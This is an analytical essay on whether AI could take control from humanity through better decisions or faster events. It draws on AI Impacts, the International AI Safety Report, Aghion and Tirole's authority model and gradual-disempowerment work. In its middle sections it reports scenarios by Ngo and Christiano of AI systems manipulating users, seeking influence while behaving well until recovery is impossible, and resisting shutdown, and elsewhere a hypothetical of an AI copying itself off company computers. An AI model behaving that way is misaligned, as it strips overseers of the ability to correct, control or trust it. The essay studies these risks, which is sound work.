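# Losing control to faster and more competent AI, and whether that would be a catastrophe

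## The two arguments and what "control" means in them

In writing about AI risk, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer effectively steer what happens. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced this worry in the early decades of computing. Most research since then deals with some kind of rebellion, such as an AI system deceiving its operators or resisting being switched off.

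Two other arguments lead to the same conclusion without requiring AI to be malicious or even disobedient. One is that people will hand their decisions to AI because it decides better than they do. The other is that events will speed up until people cannot take part in them. People already let software choose their route to work and filter their email. Some see this as a small early stage of the problem, while others see it as evidence that there is no problem.

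### The premises

The clearest short statements of both arguments date from 2024, when Katja Grace wrote them up with Nathan Young and Josh Hart for the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. They class both as arguments for "x-risk", or existential risk: roughly, the risk of human extinction or of something comparably bad and permanent. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* has five steps, which in slightly different words are these:

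1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. So people will probably give most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will also often be able to take decisions that nobody gave them, because their better judgment lets them manipulate situations.
4. Once AI systems make most of the decisions, humans will have lost control of the future.
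5. A future that humans do not control will be bad by human values.

Driving is the example. Having a human drive may soon be a disadvantage, and rare, and the same could happen wherever people now use their judgment. AI Impacts allows that the AI in step 1 might be superior only in being cheaper or faster, not wiser. For example, a system that made decisions no better than a competent clerk's, at a thousandth of the cost, could start the same process.

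AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* is shorter:

1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people less able to exert meaningful control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. The events that matter could come so fast that human involvement in them is negligible.
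4. If humans have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human lights.

This argument also uses the example of a car. A car's stopping distance includes the distance it travels while the driver reacts, which even perfect brakes don't shorten. When events move fast, people can no longer keep themselves safe in the ordinary ways, by noticing a problem while it is small, preparing for one they can foresee, and understanding a situation before they respond to it.

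"Speed" has several meanings in this argument. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, which AI Impacts treats as a special case of the argument from superiority. New AI systems may arrive faster than comparable inventions did. AI may speed up the invention of other things, such as weapons, or society itself may change faster. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, software could trade shares in milliseconds in a society that hardly changed from one decade to the next. Showing that the whole society had become too fast for its members would take different evidence.

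Each argument is about who controls the future until its last step, which is about how that future turns out. A person could accept the claims about control and still expect the future to go well, perhaps because she thinks machines will manage it better than we do. Someone else could think that a future without human control would be dreadful but see no sign that it is coming.

Neither wiki page gives a reason for its last step, though both are summaries and the page on speed is marked as incomplete. The wording of the claim also varies. The wiki says a future without human control would be bad by human values, while a shorter list, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, says it would only "probably" be bad "for humans". These are different claims. A world of pampered people who had given up all their own projects might be good for them, on some accounts of welfare,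 but bad by the values they hold now. If humanity died out and left kind and admirable successors, some people would judge that bad for humans but good by human values.

Another argument in the same list, from "competent non-aligned agents", gives some support for the last step. It includes the premise that people will not work out how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. With that premise, it is easy to see why a future controlled by AI would be bad. But the arguments from inferiority and speed then depend on a failure of alignment, that is, on AI systems whose aims do not fit what people want or what is good for them. Those arguments were interesting largely because they seemed not to need such a failure. AI Impacts concedes in a note that the ten arguments often do not rest on independent evidence.

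The objections that AI Impacts prints beside the arguments are mostly about whether people would lose control. The one on the inferiority page is that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them. One objection on the speed page, though, is about whether losing control would be a catastrophe, since it is unclear how much a civilisation's survival depends on deliberate steering. If it depends little on steering, people could lose control without being much worse off.

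### What there is to lose

The word "control" has at least two meanings in this literature. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review that a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for policymakers, defines it as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is similar. It describes the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

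All of these describe a relation between some people and a machine, which fits the two arguments awkwardly. In a country where every AI system obeys at once and stops when told to, the systems might still decide nearly everything, and people might lack the time or competence to know when to say "stop". Someone who accepts the arguments from inferiority and speed would think that people there had lost control of the future, even though they could halt any system.

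Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who discuss losing control at length rarely define control first. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably, where a goal is a state of the world that somebody desires, or a set of such states. By this definition, nobody controls the lottery by hoping to win it, because winning is possible but not reliable, or controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway. Command over things is not enough either. In their example, a farmer with a magnificent harvest stays hungry if he cannot cook.

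On this account, being in control requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening; enough capacity to cope with whatever the environment presents, which cyberneticians call requisite variety; and compatible goals across the parts of the operation. A heating system, for example, can fail for lack of capacity because its heater is too weak for a blizzard or because its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year, however powerful the heater.

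The once-a-year thermostat illustrates the speed argument. The inferiority argument concerns a different part of the control system, because it has something better at making decisions take them over. It is less obvious whether anyone loses control as a result, because control comes in levels, as Chin and colleagues stress. At the top are ideals, the "why" behind everything else. Below them are strategic goals, then tactical goals, then operational goals, which are routine and easy to check. A delivery company sets the routes and the targets, and its drivers do the driving and handle the parcels. The drivers surely make most of the individual decisions, yet the company is in control of its deliveries.

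So the fourth step of the inferiority argument cannot rest on how many decisions AI systems make, because they might make nearly all of them and still leave people in control of what matters most. A defender of the argument has to show either that AI systems will take over strategic decisions as well as operational ones, or that enough small decisions, made by systems people can no longer follow, will determine the large ones.

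Control also always belongs to someone in particular. A company may control its deliveries while a driver has lost control of his working day. AI Impacts describes "humans" losing control of the future, which raises the question of which humans had it. Some writers cited by Chin and colleagues think nobody did. One argues that we cannot lose what we never had, and others, drawing on social systems theory, argue that an outsider can perturb a complex system but never command it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* replies that someone who watches how a system behaves and shapes its conditions, so that it reliably moves towards what she wants, already has imperfect but meaningful control. This seems right, but it suggests that humanity's present control over the future is weak, and that the loss should be measured from that level rather than from imagined full control.

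People can lose control without any AI system gaining it, which matters for both arguments. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts, they can no longer serve their purpose, even if no AI system has decided a case. The loss of control described by the speed argument can take this form, with neither people nor AI in control. Oversight of AI systems therefore seems to be one important way to keep control, but not a guarantee.

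### Passive and active loss

The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes two kinds of loss of control by whether AI systems act to bring it about. In active loss of control, the systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. People may have designed or instructed them to do this, or it may be unintended. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque for meaningful oversight, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking. The report's account of passive loss draws partly on research into automation bias, people's tendency to rely complacently on automated recommendations. Competition may also push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like in order to keep up with rivals.

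In both arguments, the predicted loss of control is mainly passive. The exception is step 3 of the inferiority argument, where the loss is active because AI systems take decisions that nobody gave them. The argument does not need this step, since the shorter version in AI Impacts' list of ten arguments reaches its conclusion without it. Work on gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states, also concerns passive loss.

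Passive loss has had much less attention than active loss. The *International AI Safety Report* describes it in one paragraph, spends the rest of the section on active loss, and notes that passive loss has "received particularly limited study". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers only active loss that no human intended. A reader looking for evidence on "loss of control" will therefore find much more about scheming AI than about the passive loss these two arguments predict.

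### Definitions with the catastrophe built in

The *International AI Safety Report* defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control", with no clear way to regain it. This definition does not require a bad outcome, and the report says the consequences would not necessarily be catastrophic. For comparison, it notes that computer viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without making the internet collapse. It also acknowledges that nobody has explained in more than broad terms how loss of control would lead to catastrophe.

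The 2026 edition has a narrower definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The paper takes this to limit the term to scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk, but it acknowledges in a footnote that extinction or catastrophe will not always follow, even when control is impossible to regain. The footnote seems closer to the definition's wording, which specifies how hard it must be to regain control but doesn't require any level of harm in the meantime.

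Other definitions include harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts scenarios into three degrees by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain and does some harm, but less economic damage than American security agencies require to count an event as national in scale. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, though perhaps with great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control is "maximally severe and permanent". The playbook's summary equates this with human extinction, while its first chapter gives extinction as one example.

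Either way, strict loss of control is catastrophic by definition. That is no great problem for an emergency planner, who needs a word for what she must prevent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether losing control *leads* to catastrophe. Others also use the term in different ways. Stix and colleagues collect several definitions, including one from a statement by scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025, which describes systems outside anyone's control "posing catastrophic and existential risks". Another, from a bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, includes a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The term can therefore refer to anything from a chatbot exceeding its intended task to human extinction.

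Stix and colleagues also leave human disempowerment out of their playbook because they consider its nature too uncertain. That choice is defensible for a manual, but it excludes most of what the arguments from inferiority and speed are about.

### Kinds of disempowerment, and existential catastrophe

The most careful vocabulary for disempowerment is in a philosophy paper, *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), which distinguishes three kinds. The paper is about AI systems that actively seize power, which is not the scenario here, but the three kinds do not depend on how people became disempowered.

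*Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over her players when she decides who plays where, but she doesn't dominate them if she does so with the team's consent and for its good. On one philosophical view, a tenant is dominated if her landlord could evict her on a whim, even if he never does, and some people object to rule by a kindly AI on the same ground. Bales takes no side on this and concentrates on cases where the power is used.

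*Incapacitation* is the loss of the means to build a decent life: food and shelter, friendships, and something worthwhile to do. It can happen without anyone giving orders. A family whose well runs dry because of a nearby mine has suffered it, even if the mine's owners don't know the family exists.

*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. An everyday parallel is a foreigner who lives very well in a city but has no vote there, and so no say in what the city becomes.

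If the steering half of either argument succeeds, it establishes disenfranchisement. Domination may or may not accompany it, and establishing incapacitation would require a further account of what the AI systems, or the unsteered events, do to people's lives. Bales describes a case of disenfranchisement alone, in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and flourishes there while AI systems hold the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. He leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, because the answer depends partly on whether it would be bad. He mostly sets that question aside, remarking only that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it.

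Bales gives one reason to fear disenfranchisement, and it is the closest these sources come to an argument for the missing last step. At present, people who care whether humanity continues to exist make many of the decisions that affect it. Without them, a safeguard against extinction would be lost. But Bales assumes here that the AI systems have no concern for human flourishing, so this reason again depends on a failure of alignment. If events move too fast for anyone to keep up, as in the speed argument, the safeguard might be lost even without that failure.

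An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose wording, as quoted by Bales, refers to the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for "future desirable development". Both AI Impacts arguments conclude only that the outcome would be "bad", which is a much weaker claim. A century of misrule by machines that people then overturned would be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe. A permanent loss of control would meet the condition of permanence, but it might not destroy anything of value. Bostrom's phrase does not mention humans, and intelligent life that originated on Earth could well include the AI systems themselves. Whether the divided galaxy is an existential catastrophe therefore depends on what the machines build there, and on how much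 of a future's value lies in our having a say in it.

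## The case that decisions pass to AI because it decides better

A company can automate its routine decisions and stay in control of its business, so defenders of the argument from inferiority have to explain why people would hand over strategic decisions too. They describe a gradual process. AI systems come to make better decisions than people, or similar ones for much less money. Organisations that delegate to AI outcompete the ones that don't, which then have to delegate as well. Over time, people lose the knowledge they would need to judge the AI's decisions. They still have the right to decide, but they no longer have a good reason to use it, so it makes no difference to what happens.

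### Drifting into dependence

A well-known early statement of this argument was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and injured many others. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quotes it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He had read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who identifies Kaczynski as the author only on the next page. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but saw some merit in this one passage and felt he had to confront it.

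Kaczynski supposes machines can do everything better than people. He thinks people might then "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, though he doesn't think people would deliberately hand over power or the machines would seize it. In his scenario, as society becomes more complex and machines more intelligent, people let machines make more decisions because the results are better. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep the system running are too complex for people to make intelligently. People can't turn the machines off at that point, because they depend on them so much that doing so would amount to suicide.

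The off switch still works in this story, so it is a clear case of passive loss of control. But why wouldn't people stop halfway and keep enough skill and spare capacity to manage without the machines, as hospitals keep generators in case the power fails?

Competition is the usual explanation for why firms would hand decisions to AI. Imagine two insurers that both use AI to produce quotes. One has an experienced underwriter check every quote. The other employs no underwriters, so it sends its quotes out at once and charges less. The first insurer may be right that the checks would save more money than they cost in some future disaster, but it could lose its customers long before then. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect something similar with investments and supply chains, where firms that insist on strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. Firms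 may also prefer AI to staff because they can copy a system instead of training a new person for years, and because few of the rules and taxes on employing people apply to AI.

Competition could also take strategic decisions away from people. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that economic growth would probably speed up at least tenfold, that wages would fall, probably to very low levels, and that human values would not be the only ones shaping the future. In a remark from the same year, quoted by AI Impacts, he said he expected people to find it harder to directly control what happens once machines did nearly all productive work, "including management, investment, and the design of new machines". Businesses set their strategy through management and investment, and whoever designs the new machines influences many later decisions.

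Human knowledge may decline before AI is ready to replace it. People have less reason to train for a job they expect a machine to take, and firms have less reason to train them. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, the expectation of automation can therefore help bring it about. Christiano says in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that the most likely risk scenarios resemble a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

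Competitive pressure is strongest where results are quick and easy to compare and the loser goes out of business, as with hedge funds. A family court faces less of it, because no rival court will take its cases if it keeps its human judges. A law that made every insurer employ underwriters would also remove the advantage of doing without them, at least within one country. Restraint is harder between countries. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, thinks that some states may hold back, but that they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. So competition explains delegation by firms and armies better than delegation by courts, voters and parents, who would need some other reason to give up their decisions.

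### When overriding makes things worse

One such reason is that overruling a better decision-maker usually does harm. Here is an invented example. A loan officer and an AI system answer the same thousand yes-or-no questions about whether applicants will repay their loans. The AI is right 99% of the time and the officer 90%, and their errors are independent. On average, their answers look like this:

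| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 891 | 99 |
| AI wrong | 9 | 1 |

The officer and the AI disagree on 108 questions (10.8% of the total), and the AI is right on 99 of those, or about 92%. If the officer overrides the AI whenever they disagree, she corrects nine errors and introduces 99. Accuracy falls from 99% to 90%, the same as she would achieve without the AI. A bank that noticed this would sensibly tell her to stop, and she would lose her influence over loans even though no one had set out to take it from her.

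Her judgment would still be useful for flagging possible errors. If she investigated every disagreement with the AI and always found the right answer, the only remaining error would be the one they both made, and accuracy would rise to 99.9%. She would need 12 investigations for each error she found. If the AI alone became 99.9% accurate, she would need 112. At some point the bank would probably stop paying for this, especially if its competitors already had.

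The example assumes that the AI and the officer want the same thing. Suppose the AI is instead pursuing the bank's fees for this year, and the best answer for that goal is sometimes the wrong one for the officer's. If this happens on more than about 9% of the questions, she would do better to answer them all herself, even though the AI is right 99% of the time by its own standard.

The argument also assumes that errors are no more likely when the stakes are high. Routinely overriding the system introduces eleven errors for each one it corrects, so it would be worthwhile only if the errors it corrected were, on average, more than eleven times as costly as those it introduced. That could be true if the system handled ordinary loans very well but failed in a financial crisis. The bank could not tell this from the system's average accuracy, because crises are rare.

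Whether the errors are independent matters much less. Even if the AI erred only on questions that the officer got right, it would be right in 91% of their disagreements.

In a typical disagreement, the odds are eleven to one against the officer, so she needs strong evidence that a particular case is an exception, such as news that the town's main employer is about to close. She may have this kind of evidence if she has spent years talking to applicants, but probably won't if she has spent those years approving the AI's answers.

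### Keeping the right to decide

Economists have studied the same problem in human organisations. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). Different people often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

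In the model, a boss and a subordinate consider projects that look identical until someone investigates them. At least one project would be very bad for each of them, so neither would choose blindly. By making an effort, the boss has a probability *E* of finding out what every project is worth, and the subordinate has a probability *e*. The boss's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his interests fit hers. If she knows what the projects are worth, she chooses her favourite. If only he knows, she approves whatever he proposes, because she would expect to do worse by choosing for herself. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect to receive

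*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The subordinate has real authority when he knows about the projects and his superior doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. She could overrule him in any of these cases, but has no reason to.

The model also gives a reason why she might remain ignorant. She receives *B* if she knows what the projects are worth and *e*α*B* on average if she relies on him, so knowing is worth an extra (1 − α*e*)*B* to her. Suppose that α is 0.95. If the subordinate knows about the projects half the time, she gains about 0.53*B* from knowing about them too. If he knows 99% of the time, she gains only about 0.06*B*, so she has less reason to learn as he gets better. If an AI system takes his place, people may lose the knowledge to judge its decisions simply because they gain too little from acquiring it.

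A subordinate also has more real authority if his boss has too much to supervise, or if decisions are too urgent for her to investigate. Both seem likely for people who supervise AI. The harm done by reversing a decision matters too. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who can act without asking first. His boss can stop him afterwards, but only at some loss to herself, as when a legislature impeaches a president. She will stop him only if letting him continue would be worse for her, so if stopping him were always worse, she would never use her right to do it. Kaczynski's machines, which nobody dares to turn off, are an extreme case.

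Losing real authority does not necessarily make the boss worse off. Subordinates who expect less interference put in more effort, and when α is close to 1 she gets nearly what she would have chosen herself. So the model supports the claim that control can pass to a better-informed decision-maker without anyone seizing it, but whether this is bad for her depends largely on α. A low α would also give her a reason to stay informed, provided she realised it was low. If it were 0.5, she would gain about half of *B* from knowing about the projects, even if her subordinate knew about them 99% of the time.

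Formal authority can be useful even to someone who can't judge a proposal. Aghion and Tirole note that in one version of their model, the boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows that his project is not harmful. This works only if he has evidence that she can check. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse and permanently give up many of the things their AI could do. They can still refuse, but competition makes it harder to do so.

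Real authority can also pass to the people who make an AI instead of to the AI itself. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that drafts the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager signs off on every decision. But the company that sells the system has already influenced its recommendations through training. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after training in values such as safety and honesty. After that training, the model was much less able to change its recommendations, even when circumstances gave it legitimate reasons to. Customers can't undo this with better prompts. Managers who rely on such a system may therefore lose control to its makers, which is a real loss for them but not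 a loss of control by humanity.

### Judging a better decision-maker

The boss in the model knows how far she can trust her subordinate, but the boss in a popular analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra does not. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. He has no adult he trusts to advise him, and the company's wealth attracts many applicants. In a later version that AI Impacts quotes, he can try interviews, work trials and references, but none of these reliably separates applicants who care about him from those who only know how to appear to.

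The child has good reason to delegate, since he can't run the company himself. He keeps his formal authority because he still owns the company, but he has no way to find out α. Cotra's point is that people training AI may have to reward systems much more capable than themselves for behaviour that they only partly understand. The child will grow up, so in that respect his position is better than ours might be.

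Richard Ngo, another AI researcher whom AI Impacts quotes, suggests that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) might deceive people into deploying them widely and then exploit their positions. AGIs are AI systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In his scenario, AGIs working as personal assistants could manipulate users' emotions and give them biased information, while people gave the AGIs more and more responsibility, including for designing more advanced AGIs. Eventually the AGIs would effectively control large corporations.

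This is the active loss of control in step 3 of AI Impacts' argument, and it depends on AI systems having goals that differ from their users' goals. One AI Impacts author is, on average, 80% confident that the people quoted in the argument would endorse this use of their words.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* combines passive and active loss. It describes what he expects if people fail to solve "intent alignment", which roughly means making AI systems that try to do what their users want. In the first half, the trouble comes from goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to learn by trial and error how to persuade people than how to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for those that score well. Police might reduce complaints by hiding their failures.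 Advisers might manipulate investors who want to improve the world into thinking that they have done so.

These investors have formal authority without real authority, and they are worse off than the boss in the economic model because they think they are getting what they want. People could try to repair the measures, and would succeed for a while. Eventually the system would be too complex for people to reason about, and they would need AI to make the repairs, which would mean giving it another measurable goal. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because for a time they really would be getting richer.

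In the second half of the story, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. They behave well while this is useful to them and stop once people can no longer recover from a widespread failure. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which leaders find that they have only "nominal authority", as when a general gives an order and nothing happens. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's paper has a different problem, because her orders would be obeyed but she doesn't know which order would help. Testing whether AI systems obey could therefore rule out the general's problem but not the boss's.

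### Institutions that no longer need people

Cotra, Ngo and Christiano all assume at some point that AI systems will have goals that differ from people's. Kulveit and colleagues try to avoid this assumption. They argue that people could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions, because the institutions using AI would no longer have much reason to serve people.

Today, economies and governments do broadly what people want, though with many failures, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters at least as much that institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey him. Terrible regimes have existed, but they could not ignore basic human needs forever without collapsing. Every known large society has needed its people, so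 this protection is easy to overlook and nobody has been able to measure it directly.

In the *economy*, people are both the main producers and the main customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has been around 60% for over a century. Shops sell coffee to people because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. Earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work and left people to do others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. If AI can do both, there may be nothing left for people to move on to, and most income would no longer go to workers. Rising wages would not rule this out, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

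On *culture*, they treat ideas and practices as competitors that survive by spreading. Until now, all of these have needed human hosts, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas themselves, which could let harmful ideas last longer, and the faster pace of change would give people less time to learn to resist them. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data for later models, some of which readily imitate it. This shows that machines can help preserve a piece of culture, but it is weak evidence that culture can survive without people, because Sydney spread through people's fascination with it.

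A state needs its citizens' taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which has less need to listen to its citizens. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and help governments stop protests before they begin. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need AI to understand their own rights. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so dependence on taxpayers can't be the only thing that makes a state responsive.

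Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to correct another moves the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for its own. If the state protected people from manipulative AI content, it would gain power over what they read and believed. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Influence over one institution makes it easier to gain influence over the others, whether or not this is good for people.

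How bad the result would be depends on whether the disempowerment is relative or absolute. If it is *relative*, people may be richer than they are now but have a shrinking share of wealth and influence. They might still vote and own property while AI systems made most of the decisions that mattered. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them. If disempowerment is *absolute*, people struggle to meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep them alive. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar prediction about robot industries, but he thought governments could use taxes to support people in style on the products of robot labour, "perhaps for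 a long while".

The case for relative disempowerment has a gap, because somebody still receives the income from AI. If a few thousand shareholders receive it and decide how to spend it, most people lose influence but humanity doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems might make the owners' decisions for them, or even in effect own themselves. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, whose wealth did not preserve its power through the industrial revolution. But the aristocrats lost their power to other people. Humanity as a whole would lose power only if the owners gave up real authority over their wealth, so the argument still depends on the process that Aghion and Tirole describe.

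Absolute disempowerment would also require AI-run businesses to compete with people for scarce resources, and states to fail to make up for what people lost, perhaps because they no longer needed their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. They also regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. This is a judgment about the value of being in control, and their account of how people would lose control doesn't support it.

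They suggest several remedies, including taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and ways to measure how much influence people still have. They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, since the more companies and countries lose by a limit, the more they will want to get round it. In their view, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. One of their more hopeful suggestions is to give people AI delegates, which could represent their interests faithfully and keep up with the competition. This might well help, but each person, like the eight-year-old, would then have to judge whether her delegate was representing her.

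## The case that events move too fast for people to take part

A machine may escape human control just by finishing before people understand what it is doing, even if it is no wiser than they are. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made this argument in a lecture in December 1959. He was replying to people who thought humans could always interfere with a machine because they had built it.

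Wiener (1960) argues in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may take longer to understand a machine's behaviour than the machine takes to act, even if they may eventually be able to work out any part of it. Their criticism therefore "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Like AI Impacts, he uses the example of a car, which may hit a wall before its driver can react.

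People need information as well as the power to act. Wiener gives the example of a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but can't stand because he can't feel what position his body is in. Similarly, people with a working off switch may "not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

A machine that takes months to do harm can still be too fast for its owner to stop if news reaches him slowly enough. Wiener imagines a bottle factory that maximises production. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, he has an enormous stock of bottles that he can't sell and that may bankrupt him.

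Wiener concludes that if people can't effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Speed does no harm if the purpose is right. If it is slightly wrong, people will notice and correct the error in a slow machine, but a fast one may finish before they can. This provides some of the missing support for the last step of AI Impacts' argument, since almost any plan contains errors that somebody has to correct along the way, but it doesn't establish how bad the uncorrected errors would be.

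### Four kinds of speed

AI Impacts distinguishes four kinds of speed. Wiener is mainly concerned with one of them, fast action by machines, which is a problem for individual decisions. For example, a bank's fraud software might freeze a customer's account before anyone at the bank has looked at the case.

When AI development, invention or social change speeds up, people have less time to learn from what happens. Safety testers may still be studying one AI system when its maker replaces it with the next. A laboratory may invent a new weapon before anyone has a defence against the last one, or a law on AI tutors may come into force after schools have stopped using them. A quicker reviewer, who could help the bank's customer, would do little for a parliament that has to see how one policy turns out before it can write a better one.

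In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought expects rapid progress in AI to raise a series of difficult questions, such as what rights digital beings should have and who should own resources in space. Society would have to answer them much faster than its institutions normally work, and by default would have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

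The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, makes a related point about warning shots, which are early incidents that reveal a larger danger. If highly capable AI agents that can plan strategically arrive very soon after the first serious warning shots, the evidence will have less time to influence research and decisions. For example, if an AI system copies itself out of a company's computers in January and much more dangerous systems are three years away, researchers can find out why it happened and legislators can pass a law, but most of that work will come too late if those systems are due in March.

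People do sometimes respond quickly. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model with extraordinary hacking abilities. The policy writer Dean Ball wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that it changed the political mood in Washington within weeks. But he thought the direction of policy was still unclear, and he had long feared that policymakers would panic and regulate too strictly once they took such dangers seriously.

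### When waiting for a person pays

For a single decision, it is possible to work out roughly when a human check is worth the delay. Waiting for a reviewer pays if

Human review is worth the delay when (chance of an error) × (chance that the reviewer catches it) × (harm from the error) > (harm per minute of delay) × (minutes of delay).

Suppose an AI system chooses cargo routes for a shipping company and makes a serious mistake 0.5% of the time, a human reviewer catches 60% of these mistakes, and each uncaught mistake costs $20,000. Review is then worth 0.005 × 0.6 × $20,000, or $60 per decision. If the reviewer takes 30 minutes and each minute of delay costs $1, the company should wait for her, because the delay costs only $30. At $10 a minute, the delay costs $300, so the company should go ahead without her.

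If the mistake would cost $2 million, review is worth $6,000 and the company should wait in either case. The longest delays that would be worthwhile are:

| Cost of an error | Value of review | Longest wait at $1 a minute | Longest wait at $10 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $60 | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| $2 million | $6,000 | 100 hours | 10 hours |

The calculation leaves out the reviewer's wages, and counting them would make review less worthwhile. Review also becomes less valuable as the AI makes fewer mistakes, or as people lose the skill to catch them. Delay becomes more expensive if the company's customers and rivals speed up. At $500 a minute, a 30-minute wait would cost $15,000, and the company would stop waiting for review even on the $2 million decisions.

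Speed is therefore likely to remove people from frequent, low-stakes decisions first. Frequency matters because more decisions require more reviewers. If each review takes half an hour, a system that makes a thousand decisions a day needs more than sixty full-time reviewers.

Missile defence is an exception, because a late decision may be as bad as a wrong one. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* discusses cruise missiles that travel at four miles per second, fast enough to cover 1,200 miles in five minutes. People generally review and approve the decisions of automated weapons systems, but faster missiles increase the pressure to launch defences without human approval. Delay may do little harm until the last moment at which a defence could work, and enormous harm after that.

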